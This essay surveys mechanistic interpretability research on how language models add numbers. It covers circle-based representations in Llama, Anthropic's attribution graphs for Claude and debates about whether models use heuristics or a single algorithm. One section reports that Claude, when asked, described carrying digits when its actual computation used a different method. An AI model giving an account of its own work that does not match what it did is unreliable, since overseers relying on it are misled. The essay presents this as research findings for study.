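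Then they patched "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer 14. Patches from month questions produced the predicted number more than 60 percent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and never produced a month. The researchers suggest that the model leaves the hundreds digit unspecified because sums of months never need one. Patches from different questions whose answer is March produced either 3 or 15, which is hard to explain if layer 18 already holds the month.

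When asked for the month twenty months after October, the model answers incorrectly, yet the patch brings out 30, the correct sum of 20 and 10. The patch brought out the correct sum in 63 percent of cases taken from wrongly answered questions about months, which is about the same as the rate for all questions about months. The addition therefore seems to work equally well whether or not the final answer is right, and the error comes later, when the model has to convert 30 into June.

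In another experiment, the researchers trained linear probes on ordinary sums to read the position of a + b on circles of every period up to 150, and focused on the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used the probes' directions to set a new sum in the other tasks. For example, "Four months after March" has the sum 7, and moving the position on every circle to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, this worked for months, weekdays and hours, although the probes had not been trained on any of these tasks.

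However, the steering worked only when the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size, and its effect varied by question. It mostly failed on "three months after January" and mostly succeeded on "seven months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the study, concedes that the story is "compelling, but incomplete". Steering at ten times the normal strength can show that later layers respond to these directions, but not how much they rely on them in an ordinary run. The patches between tasks are better evidence because they used states the model had produced itself.

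### How 28 neurons add

Feucht and colleagues used ordinary addition to select the 28 neurons whose output vectors encode the sum, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in layer 18's MLP. Using the same criterion, they selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

The 28 fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period-5 group fires in a pattern that repeats whenever the sum grows by five, and its output vector lies mostly in the plane of the circle with period 5. Each neuron contributes an arrow in that plane, longer or shorter depending on how strongly it fires, and the six arrows of the group add up to one that points roughly at the right position. For 6 + 8, the groups would work out that

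- modulo 2, 0 + 0 = 0
- modulo 5, 1 + 3 = 4
- modulo 10, 6 + 8 = 4

and the larger circles settle that the answer is 14 and not 4 or 24. Nothing in this requires a carry.

The components with short periods help separate the correct answer from nearby numbers. When the researchers removed only the two neurons with period 2, which distinguish odd sums from even ones, probability moved from the correct answer to the numbers immediately next to it.

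Llama's neurons also differ from GPT-J's in a way that bears on the missing step. Each one takes two separate readings of the running state, x, and multiplies them:

output = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) × d

where g and u are the patterns it responds to, d is its output vector and SiLU is a function that mostly suppresses negative values. In the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading mainly for the starting time and the other mainly for the offset. One of them has a first reading that responds to hours divisible by five and a second that responds to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. Products of a feature of a and a feature of b are just what the Clock's identities call for. So the multiplying neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected of giving Llama a different algorithm could be what lets it run something close to theirs. Nobody has shown that the products add up in that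 way, and in plain addition all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both readings.

The ablations show how much depends on these neurons. All figures are percentages of correct answers, with offsets of at most one cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in this MLP | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95 | 86 | 24 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 | 15 | 8 |
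| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 | 20 | 14 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 | 16 | 4 |

Removing about 14,000 other neurons did far less damage than removing these 28. This is a stronger comparison than the one in the heuristics study, where the control neurons were mostly inactive. When only the 28 remained, most of the extra errors were on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons with long periods.

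With all 28 neurons set to zero, the model still got 24 percent of sums and half of the questions about hours right. "Only the 28" also refers to a single MLP, with every other layer intact. The experiment therefore shows that these neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution, but it doesn't establish that they account for most of the model's ability to add.

### From 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues did not analyze how the model converts 14 to February. This is a serious omission, because the model seems to fail most often at this step. Someone who fully understood the 28 neurons could predict that the model will probably arrive at 30 for "twenty months after October", but not which month it will name.

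Accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. With offsets of up to a year, accuracy on months fell from 81 to 19 percent when the question was about the month a pregnant woman would give birth. Removing the 28 neurons lowered it further, to 13 percent, while keeping only those neurons in the layer raised it from 19 to 27 percent. So the module still contributes, but whether the answer is correct depends on something else.

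Weekdays are the least convincing case. When the researchers patched weekday questions into addition, the numbers came out four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5. Steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They call this "messy" and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days. A match is easier to get if the numbering can change to suit each experiment. The ablations don't depend on any numbering, so they are better evidence that weekdays use the same neurons.

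These results come from one model and from questions that count forward. The researchers did not ask it which month is four months before July, or how many months lie between July and September.

### How many models share the circles

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every language model they examined, including models that aren't transformers. They also found the peaks in much older word vectors and, without using any model, in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

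A peak is therefore poor evidence that a model can use a circle. To see why, suppose that a model places each number on a line at

position = last digit + B × (number of complete tens)

Suppose a model places each number on a line at its last digit plus B times the number of complete tens. If B is close to zero, all numbers ending in 7 sit together, and a linear probe can read the last digit. If B is 100, the numbers 0 to 9 sit at 0 to 9, the numbers 10 to 19 at 100 to 109, and so on. The total Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases. But when B is 100, the last digits cycle along the line, and a linear probe can only cut the line into ten stretches. For the numbers up to 999, it can get at most 10.9 percent of last digits right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that a linear probe can't succeed without Fourier power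 at the relevant period, but can fail however much power there is.

This also happens in practice. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored about 0 after training on the same text, despite having more Fourier power at period 10. The Fourier transform that Kantamneni and Tegmark began with therefore proves little, and their case rests on the patching.

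Large pretrained models do pass the probe. Eight of them, from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, scored above 98 for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. Some also encode remainders with no obvious use in base 10. Llama 3 8B scored 99.8 modulo 3, and the largest model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 84 modulo 7. These models probably encode more about a number than a helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 captures.

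Training on addition does not always produce circles either. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, and those that processed numbers of up to nine digits in three-digit chunks developed clear circles. Each chunk of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, so this task includes modular addition. Transformers trained with every number and every sum as a single token developed no usable circles with these periods, and some never generalized to new sums. Llama 3 also receives numbers up to 999 as single tokens, so its circles probably come more from the way numbers appear in text, or from training on longer numbers, than from training on sums like 47 + 25.

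Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim of generality in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. They compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all share the same 63 strongest frequencies, although they chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement. A probe built from sine waves usually recovered more than 90 percent of the numbers mentioned in ordinary sentences, and a probe trained on one middle layer of a model also worked on others.

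They also report that pushing the running state toward the expected wave pattern corrected up to 30 percent of wrong multiplications and 42 percent of wrong divisions. But they pushed it toward the correct answer's pattern, so although the model can use such a pattern when given one, the result doesn't establish whether a cleaner pattern would have led it to the answer.

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found an exception to the wave pattern in OLMo 2 32B, and Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, so "universal" is too strong a word for the pattern. Models that share a representation may also still add numbers in different ways. The evidence for a common addition module in layer 18 comes only from Llama 3.1 8B.

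### Sums that don't fit in one token

The helix account covers sums that a model produces as a single token. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a harder problem, in which Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers and writes the answer one digit at a time, from the left. The model can't avoid carries in this task.

Their account is that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the columns add up to 5, 14 and 11. The amount that flows into the hundreds column is

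14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounded down, 1.51 gives a carry of 1, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6, as in 651. Slight noise in the model's estimate wouldn't change the carry for 1.51, but it can easily push 0.98 past 1, which makes the carry 1 instead of 0 and the digit one too high. Errors should therefore cluster where the true value is close to a whole number, and Wen and colleagues report that they do.

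Most of their evidence comes from probes and two-dimensional maps of the final layer, where the model's output digit is nearly determined, so the evidence shows more about the form of the carry than about how the model computes it. But rounding a noisy estimate to a whole number is a different procedure from rotating on several circles, and it produces digits that are off by one rather than sums that are off by ten.

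## The mixed view: several mechanisms working in parallel

A model may also run several mechanisms at once on a single problem, some general and some narrow, so it could use both heuristics and a unified algorithm. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found parallel mechanisms in a small network. Their one-layer transformer, trained to add whole numbers, handles the digits in parallel streams and uses different algorithms for different digit positions.

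The main evidence from a large model comes from two papers Anthropic published in March 2025, both studying its lightweight commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the method used in both and applied it to addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to a wide range of other tasks.

### Attribution graphs

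Neurons in large models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. So the researchers trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the outputs of Claude's MLP layers. It has 30 million units, called *features*, but training penalizes having many active at once, so only about 235 are active on a typical token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 6.

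An *attribution graph* maps how the active features influence one another and the answer on one prompt. The influence of feature s on a later feature t is

A = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is how active s is and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. All the influences on a feature add up to its input. To make this addition possible, the researchers hold Claude's attention fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it. They also add correction terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Finally, they remove the weak features and connections and group similar features by hand.

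The graph describes the imitation, which may not work the way Claude does. When the best transcoder replaced the MLP layers of a smaller research model, it chose the same next token as the original model only half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest cases. The researchers therefore test their graphs by changing features inside the real model, usually by setting a group of features to the negative of their normal activity. Some of these tests are almost certain to succeed, because when attention is fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next one follows almost automatically. The effects on Claude's answers are much better evidence, although the researchers typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

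### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". Haiku gets every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 right in this format, so the researchers could plot each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums, much as Nikankin and colleagues did for neurons.

Part of the graph estimates the sum at more than one level of precision. For example, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into one for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for "6 plus 9", which activates one for sums ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

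This method needs no carry, because the estimate of 92 already supplies the 9 in the tens place. In this simplified picture, the estimate only has to be within five of the right answer. If the estimate were 89, then 85 would be closer than 95, and the answer would be ten too low.

The "6 plus 9" feature is what the researchers call a *lookup table* feature, since it acts like one entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums. They offer a neat argument for why the network needs such a step. Suppose that a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, and that the feature fires when the total is positive. Then, writing f(a, b) for the total,

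f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" should fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and neither of those is 5. The network can't detect a sum in one step this way, but it can first detect particular combinations and then pool them. (The argument doesn't cover neurons that multiply two readings, as Llama's do, so other models may not need this step.)

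The interventions mostly support the view that the two calculations are separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path shut down but the size estimate remained, and Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the size features did not affect the last-digit path. When the researchers suppressed the "6 plus 9" feature, Claude's preferred answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if the size estimate was still working.

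### How the graph relates to the other two accounts

Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same rules as Nikankin and colleagues. Almost none of the features represent the full answer until the last few layers. But the features build on one another, so Ameisen and colleagues propose replacing the "bag of heuristics" with a "Graph of Heuristics". The graph shows how early rules provide inputs to later ones, which the ablations of single rules could not show.

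They regard the helix account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* as complementary, since its circles also represent a number's last digit and its size. However, some important features, such as those for numbers that start with 9 or 95, don't correspond to any simple wave.

The transcoder is poorly suited to deciding between the two descriptions. Its training rewards few active features, so it would probably cut a smooth circle into many pieces, each of which would look like a rule. The researchers acknowledge that their features may not be the most economical way to divide up the computation. They leave open whether the addition features share a geometric structure that would make them simpler to describe.

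### The same features in citations and astronomy

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no sum. Lindsey and colleagues give these examples:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, a period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45.
- In a financial table, costs rise by about $9,000 a row, and $35,820 follows $26,880.
- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the next number is the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

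Replacing the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year in the citation from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the feature's activity alone, because the last digit changed as addition requires.

The feature can also supply an intermediate result. To complete "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, Claude must add 4 and 5 without answering 9. The features for 4 + 5 push toward the answer 9, but other features detect the remaining multiplication and help pass the 9 to that step.

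A mechanism can be narrow in one respect and general in another. The "6 plus 9" mechanism covers a single entry of the addition table, but it works in sums, tables and citations, much as the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama serve both sums and calendar questions. Calling it just "a heuristic" or just "a general mechanism" would therefore be incomplete. The researchers studying Claude don't know how it recognizes that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the numbers to add. Any prediction about how it handles unfamiliar texts would depend on knowing both.

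### What Claude says when asked

The researchers also asked Claude for 36 + 59 in an ordinary conversation, then asked how it had found the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their graph for the sum in this conversation showed the same estimates and lookups as before.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns its method of adding separately. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, concludes that Claude seems unaware of its own method. The graph captures only part of the computation, so it can't rule out a carry elsewhere. Still, nothing in it matches Claude's description, and a written explanation is a poor way to find out which mechanism produced an answer.

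### How common parallel mechanisms are

Parallel mechanisms appear in many tasks besides addition. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answers "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", so it does use the intermediate step. But the graph also contains connections from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas. When Claude names Michael Jordan's sport, one path promotes basketball in particular and another promotes sports in general. In a model trained to have odd biases, a general bias mechanism and a separate recipe-specific one both contributed to a habit of recommending chocolate.

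Lindsey and colleagues write that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception", and that almost every prompt they investigated has several paths. This finding calls for caution because their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample. The method also works badly when the important step is determining which tokens the attention heads attend to, because its graphs take attention patterns as given. For example, on a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph shows that Claude picks the option marked as correct, but not how that option came to be marked.

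The features may also be too specific, a problem known as *feature splitting*. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the generality they observe is a lower bound, since two different features may belong to one mechanism. By the same reasoning, a count of parallel paths may be too high, because splitting could make a single general mechanism look like several narrow ones.

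This worry applies less to the addition result than to most others, because the size and last-digit paths respond differently when researchers intervene on them. Its labels are also the most reliable, but the researchers still mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5, and noticed the error only after plotting the feature over all 10,000 sums. No such complete plot exists for the Texas or basketball examples.

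### The thesis that heuristics are all there is

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the stronger view that everything a neural network does consists of heuristics in each layer whose outputs feed heuristics in later layers. On this view, networks handle new situations by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. Search, planning and models of the world may exist, but they too consist of heuristics. The post adds that learning more heuristics, and more ways to combine them, is enough to reach artificial general intelligence and beyond.

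The post defines a heuristic as a simple, local and understandable function learned from the training data, and counts any logical or arithmetical operation as one. Such a function can be right on every input. The Clock algorithm consists of multiplications and additions, so by this definition it too is a composition of heuristics. The claim that heuristics are "all there is" is then nearly true by definition, and it doesn't conflict with the claim that a network runs a unified algorithm.

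The author calls this the theory's biggest weakness, because with a large enough bag, one can break anything down into heuristics. The author's defense is that people should be able to understand the breakdown, a claim that could turn out false. A reader objected that this doesn't follow from the theory, since logic gates are easy to understand but a computer built from them is not. The author replied that automated tools would help and that people would rarely need to understand so many heuristics at once.

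The reader also suggested making the idea a real hypothesis by adding limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five earlier ones and influences fewer than five later ones, or that a model contains fewer than 50 layers of heuristics. The author preferred to wait for more experiments before adding such limits, and conceded that the hypothesis did not yet make many concrete predictions.

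Another reader cited experiments in which GPT-4 decoded messages with every letter shifted by a fixed number of places. With written-out reasoning, it did unusually well on shifts of 13, which are by far the most common in online text, and this suggests a specialized heuristic. But it also did much better on shifts of one place than their rarity would suggest. The reader took this as a sign of a general, error-prone procedure that gets worse with each additional step. The author answered that the model could have a heuristic for moving each letter to the next and a limited ability to chain them, then granted that such a chain might count as an algorithm. By this point the disagreement was largely about wording. Still, the author's version gives researchers specific things to look for, namely parts of the network that turn a into b and b into c, and other parts that chain them.

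In November 2024 the author narrowed the claim about general intelligence. The author suggested dropping the term and predicted that all deep neural networks would be based on heuristics for the next ten years, however capable they became. The author also accepted that a model would probably learn a general algorithm for arithmetic in the limit, but expected that AI could transform society well before then. The prediction now has a deadline, but it can't be proved wrong unless someone specifies what a network not based on heuristics would look like.

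### What could count against the mixed view

The account of 36 + 59 can be tested. If the last digit and the size came from one inseparable calculation, suppressing "ends in 6" should have disrupted both. The account also predicts two kinds of error: answers that are off by ten when the size estimate drifts too far, and answers of about the right size with a wrong last digit when a lookup fails. Haiku makes no errors on these sums, but Ameisen and colleagues found similar, less precise features in an 18-layer research model that gets 98.6 percent of them right. Researchers could check that model's roughly 140 wrong answers for both kinds of error. Finding only errors of ten would not favor this account over a helix, which can also produce them.

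The general claim that models run several mechanisms at once rules out far less than a claim about specific mechanisms. The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds up scores from five circles, and one could call this five parallel mechanisms or one algorithm. Without a rule for counting mechanisms, the mixed view fits either answer. It is more useful as a warning against assuming that a mechanism found in a model is the only one.

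To predict behavior, the mixed view would also have to specify which mechanism prevails when they disagree. The route through Texas and the shortcut from Dallas both lead to Austin, so Claude's ordinary answer doesn't show which is stronger. The swap to California suggests that the longer route can override the shortcut, at least at the intervention strength the researchers used. The balance might be different for another city, and an attribution graph measures it for only one prompt, after the model has processed that prompt.

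## Whether the heuristics are parts of one algorithm

Suppose a neuron in Llama fires most strongly when a sum is 2 more than a multiple of 5, and its output vector makes answers such as 17, 22 and 27 more likely. Nikankin and colleagues would call this neuron a modulo rule. Feucht and colleagues would put it in the group of neurons that compute the sum's position on the circle with period 5. Both descriptions can be true of the same neuron, so part of the dispute may be about the level at which to describe the model.

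The labeling program in the heuristics study can't determine whether the heuristics are parts of one algorithm, because a neuron that follows a smooth wave can get a perfect score for matching a rule. A neuron whose activity on a sum s is cos(2π(s − 2)/5), with negative values cut off at zero, is most active on exactly the sums that leave remainder 2 when divided by 5, so the program would label it a modulo rule. Digit patterns can arise in the same way. A wave with period 100 that peaks at 64.5 is highest from 60 to 69, from 160 to 169 and so on, which the program would label "6 in the tens place". The neuron that Nikankin and colleagues give as their example of this rule favors 164, 163 and 464, all close to the peaks of such a wave. Three tokens are weak evidence, but they fit the wave at least as well as the digit rule.

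### 18 + 4 from its remainders

Feucht and colleagues illustrate their account by asking what time it will be four hours after 18:00. In their plot, the groups of neurons with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 each point to roughly the right position for 22.

It helps to treat the groups as strict rules first. The table applies them one after another to the numbers from 0 to 99.

| Rule | Calculation | Answers still possible |
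|---|---|---|
| Remainder modulo 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | the 50 even numbers |
| Remainder modulo 5 | 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves 2 | 2, 12, 22, … , 92 |
| Remainder modulo 10 | 8 + 4 = 12, which leaves 2 | the same ten numbers |
| Remainder modulo 20 | 18 + 4 = 22, which leaves 2 | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |
| Rough size | between 13 and 31 | 22 |

The remainders and the rough size determine the answer only in combination. Numbers with the same remainder modulo 20 are at least 20 apart, so an estimate within nine of the true sum leaves only one of them. This is true for any two numbers, not just 18 and 4. The four periods have 37 possible remainders in total, and so 37 rules, but one sentence describes them all: add the two numbers' remainders, and favor the answers that have the same remainder as the total.

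As strict rules, the ones for 2, 5 and 10 are redundant, because the remainder modulo 20 determines the other three. But circles don't exclude answers; they only give them lower scores. If each circle scores a candidate c with cos(2π(22 − c)/T), as in the Clock algorithm, and all circles count equally, the scores are:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Total | Total without period 2 |
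|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 or 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 or 24 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 21 or 23 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 2.07 |

The numbers 2 and 42 tie with 22, so the model needs longer periods or a size estimate to exclude them. The circle with period 20 scores 22 only 0.05 higher than 21. Most of the separation comes from the circle with period 2. Without it, the lead of 22 over 21 and 23 shrinks from 2.93 to 0.93, and those two numbers have the next-highest scores. Feucht and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed the two parity neurons and probability moved to the numbers next to the right answer.

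Those two neurons are also good examples of heuristics. One fires when an even and an odd number give an odd sum. The other fires only when two even numbers give an even sum, so it misses even sums of two odd numbers. Someone who found only this second neuron would have good reason to classify it as a narrow rule.

### When a bag is also an algorithm

The template that McCracken and colleagues propose for modular addition rests on the same argument about levels, since it covers networks whose individual neurons differ. They also sketch an idealized network that both descriptions fit. For a modulus of 91, it would have one neuron for each of the seven remainders modulo 7 and one for each of the 13 remainders modulo 13. On any sum, two neurons fire, and the right answer is the only one whose score both of them raise. Each neuron is a heuristic, because it raises the scores of at least seven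 answers equally. The neurons form a bag, because the network adds up their contributions in no particular order. But a short description covers all 8,281 sums, so the same 20 neurons are also a unified algorithm.

A bag of heuristics can therefore also be a unified algorithm, if a short description captures how its rules fit together. The disagreement is about whether such a description exists for the rules in a language model.

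In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported an early version of this idea, that models fine-tuned on addition use Fourier features. Nikankin and colleagues called this "only a partial view", since calculations across the four operations also involve many other features, as well as heuristics that rely on the Fourier features. The heuristics could still depend on circles, then. Their response also came before the experiments on circles in Llama, so it doesn't address the strongest evidence for them.

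### A fast adder looks like a mass of local checks

A reader of the interim report on Othello-GPT, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), raised a similar objection based on circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies what circuits of a given size and depth can compute. The reader argued that any fast parallel computation looks like a bag of heuristics from the inside, and gave a standard circuit for addition as an example.

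Such a circuit works out all the carries at once instead of passing them from column to column. A column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to at least 10 and every column in between adds up to at least 9. (Textbook circuits use binary digits, but the principle is the same.) In 186 + 317, the tens add up to only 9, but the units add up to 13, so the hundreds column still receives a carry. The hundreds digit is therefore 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, and the answer is 503.

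For two ten-digit numbers, the circuit makes 55 of these checks in parallel. One checks whether the units add up to at least 10 and the tens to at least 9. A researcher who found it in a network would probably call it a heuristic, and none of the other 54 would look any more like addition. The reader made the same point about programs. A few nested loops can find the legal moves in Othello, but a processor running them performs a long series of local checks, which parallel hardware can do at the same time.

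Circuit complexity has a criterion for distinguishing the adder from an arbitrary collection of checks. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so longer numbers need a larger circuit. If the circuits for different lengths had nothing in common, each could have the answers built in, and the family of circuits could even solve problems that no computer program can. Theorists rule this out by requiring the family to be *uniform*, meaning that one program can generate the circuit for every length. On this view, an algorithm is a finite description that generates a fast circuit for each input size. The reader suggested that Othello-GPT's heuristics might form an algorithm in this sense if a short description generates them.

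But the criterion doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because uniformity is a property of an infinite family of circuits and a network is a single circuit. Any single circuit has a program that generates it, if only by printing out its parts one by one. One can still ask how much shorter a description of the network can be than a list of its parts.

The second stage of Othello-GPT, which goes from the board to the legal moves, can be described in one sentence. A move to an empty square is legal if a straight line from that square passes over one or more of the opponent's tiles and ends at one of the player's own. This rule generates all 1,036 board patterns. Researchers can also use it to work out which detectors to look for, and they found reasonably close matches for about nine in ten patterns.

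The stage that reconstructs the board is harder to describe as one algorithm. According to the report, the A4 rule doesn't carry over to other positions on the board, so shifting it along the edge doesn't give the rules for other squares. If every rule of this kind needs its own description, no description of the bag is shorter than a list of its rules. The researchers traced only the A4 rule in detail, though, and one rule is far too few to establish this.

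### Whether a transformer has a more algorithmic option

Another reader of the report doubted that Othello-GPT could have learned anything more algorithmic. A person reconstructs the board by updating it after each move, up to 60 times, but the network has only eight layers. A module that worked out which tiles each move flips would also need its own earlier outputs as inputs, and a transformer can't provide them within a single pass. If the network completes each board at layer 5, for example, the board after move 10 is available only from layer 6 onward, too late to help build the board after move 11.

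The network therefore has to combine partly worked-out information about past moves, which in Othello-GPT seems to mean information that is probably but not certainly right. The reader was also unsure that general rules would reduce the computation needed to find legal moves. A single pattern that applied anywhere on the board would still need a separate check for each place it might occur, and that may take as much computation as a separate detector for each place.

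If the reader is right, the heuristics are not evidence that training missed a better solution. But the argument only rules out step-by-step algorithms, and many problems that people solve step by step also have shallow parallel solutions. In *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky relate a transformer's layers to rounds of communication between parallel processors. They show that for some basic tasks, the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length. The base-2 logarithm of 60 is about 6, so a parallel solution might fit in eight layers. However, it is unclear whether reconstructing an Othello board is one of those tasks, and such results ignore constant factors, which matter a great deal in a network this small.

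The argument from depth is weak for addition. The parallel adder needs the same small number of steps no matter how long the numbers are, so a shortage of layers can't explain why a model adds with heuristics.

### Testing for a shared description

The argument about levels would be empty if one could always claim that some short description exists without giving it. Once someone writes the description down, the argument can be tested by checking at least three things.

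One measure is how long the description is compared with the number of cases it covers. By this measure, the existing accounts of language models do poorly. The heuristics study has 3,200 neurons for each operator, most of them with at least one label of their own. Kantamneni and Tegmark's wave formulas have 27 constants for each of 4,587 neurons, or 123,849 constants for 10,000 sums. A table of the answers would be much shorter. The comparison is a little unfair, because the formulas describe the input to thousands of neurons on every sum and not just the answer. Still, it shows that fitting waves to neurons is not the same as finding an algorithm. A unified account would derive most of those constants from a few shared ones. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found are more promising, since they fall into six groups, and the period of each group determines much of what its neurons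 do.

Researchers can also predict how a neuron responds to pairs of numbers that played no part in labeling it. Rules and waves often agree about where a neuron is most active but disagree elsewhere:

- A detector for a 6 in the tens place should respond to 60 and not to 59. The wave that peaks at 64.5 has almost the same height at both (0.96 and 0.94).
- A rule for remainder 2 modulo 5 treats all other remainders alike. A wave gives remainders 1 and 3 more activity than 0 and 4.
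- A neuron that fires for results from 150 to 180 because of a wave with period 100 should also fire from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. A range rule predicts that it won't.

This test would be fair only if the researchers limited the number of waves in advance, because enough waves added together can reproduce any pattern, including a perfectly sharp range.

Errors are the remaining check, and the circles explain one of them. When Feucht and colleagues patched a question about months into a sum, they sometimes got 114 instead of 14. Since 100 is a multiple of all six periods, 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, so the neurons in these groups cannot distinguish them. A bag that included range rules for the sum should not produce this error, because 14 and 114 fall in different ranges. This is good evidence that, in calendar questions, layer 18 passes on positions on circles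 and little information about overall size.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of a short description into a formal measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They aimed to prove that a particular model gets at least a certain share of all possible inputs right. Each proof consists of a program that computes this guaranteed share from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that the result never exceeds the true share, whatever the weights are. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

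Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy, but the proof is enormous. A guarantee that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work and is useless. Getting a high guarantee from a short proof requires knowing something about how the model works.

The researchers tried this on 151 tiny transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has a single attention head and no MLP layers. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies whatever it attends to. The table shows some of the 102 proof strategies they compared, with averages over the 151 models.

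| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 0.999 |
| Split the model into its separate paths and check each one exhaustively | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Use more of the mechanism to avoid exhaustive checks | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Also replace parts of two paths with simpler approximations | 2²¹ | 0.610 |

Splitting the model into paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee quickly, because the account of the mechanism isn't fully faithful. Ablation replaces the unexplained parts of a model with zeros or averages, but a proof has to use the worst possible values. Many small errors with no recognizable structure can then add up and leave almost no guarantee, even if they nearly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues consider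 this the main obstacle.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, however researchers arrived at it. In principle, they could therefore use it to score a list of heuristics and a circle-based account on the same scale. Unrelated rules would need a long proof, because each rule and each way the rules combine needs its own check. Rules that follow from one description could share a much shorter proof.

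*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for the MLP layer of a Pizza network with modulus 59 and 512 neurons. Researchers already knew what the layer computes from running it on every pair of numbers, but by the standard of compact proofs, this counts as no understanding of how the layer works.

Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron has one main frequency k, that its output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase φ, and that the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Up to a scaling factor, a neuron with phase φ contributes

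ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ)

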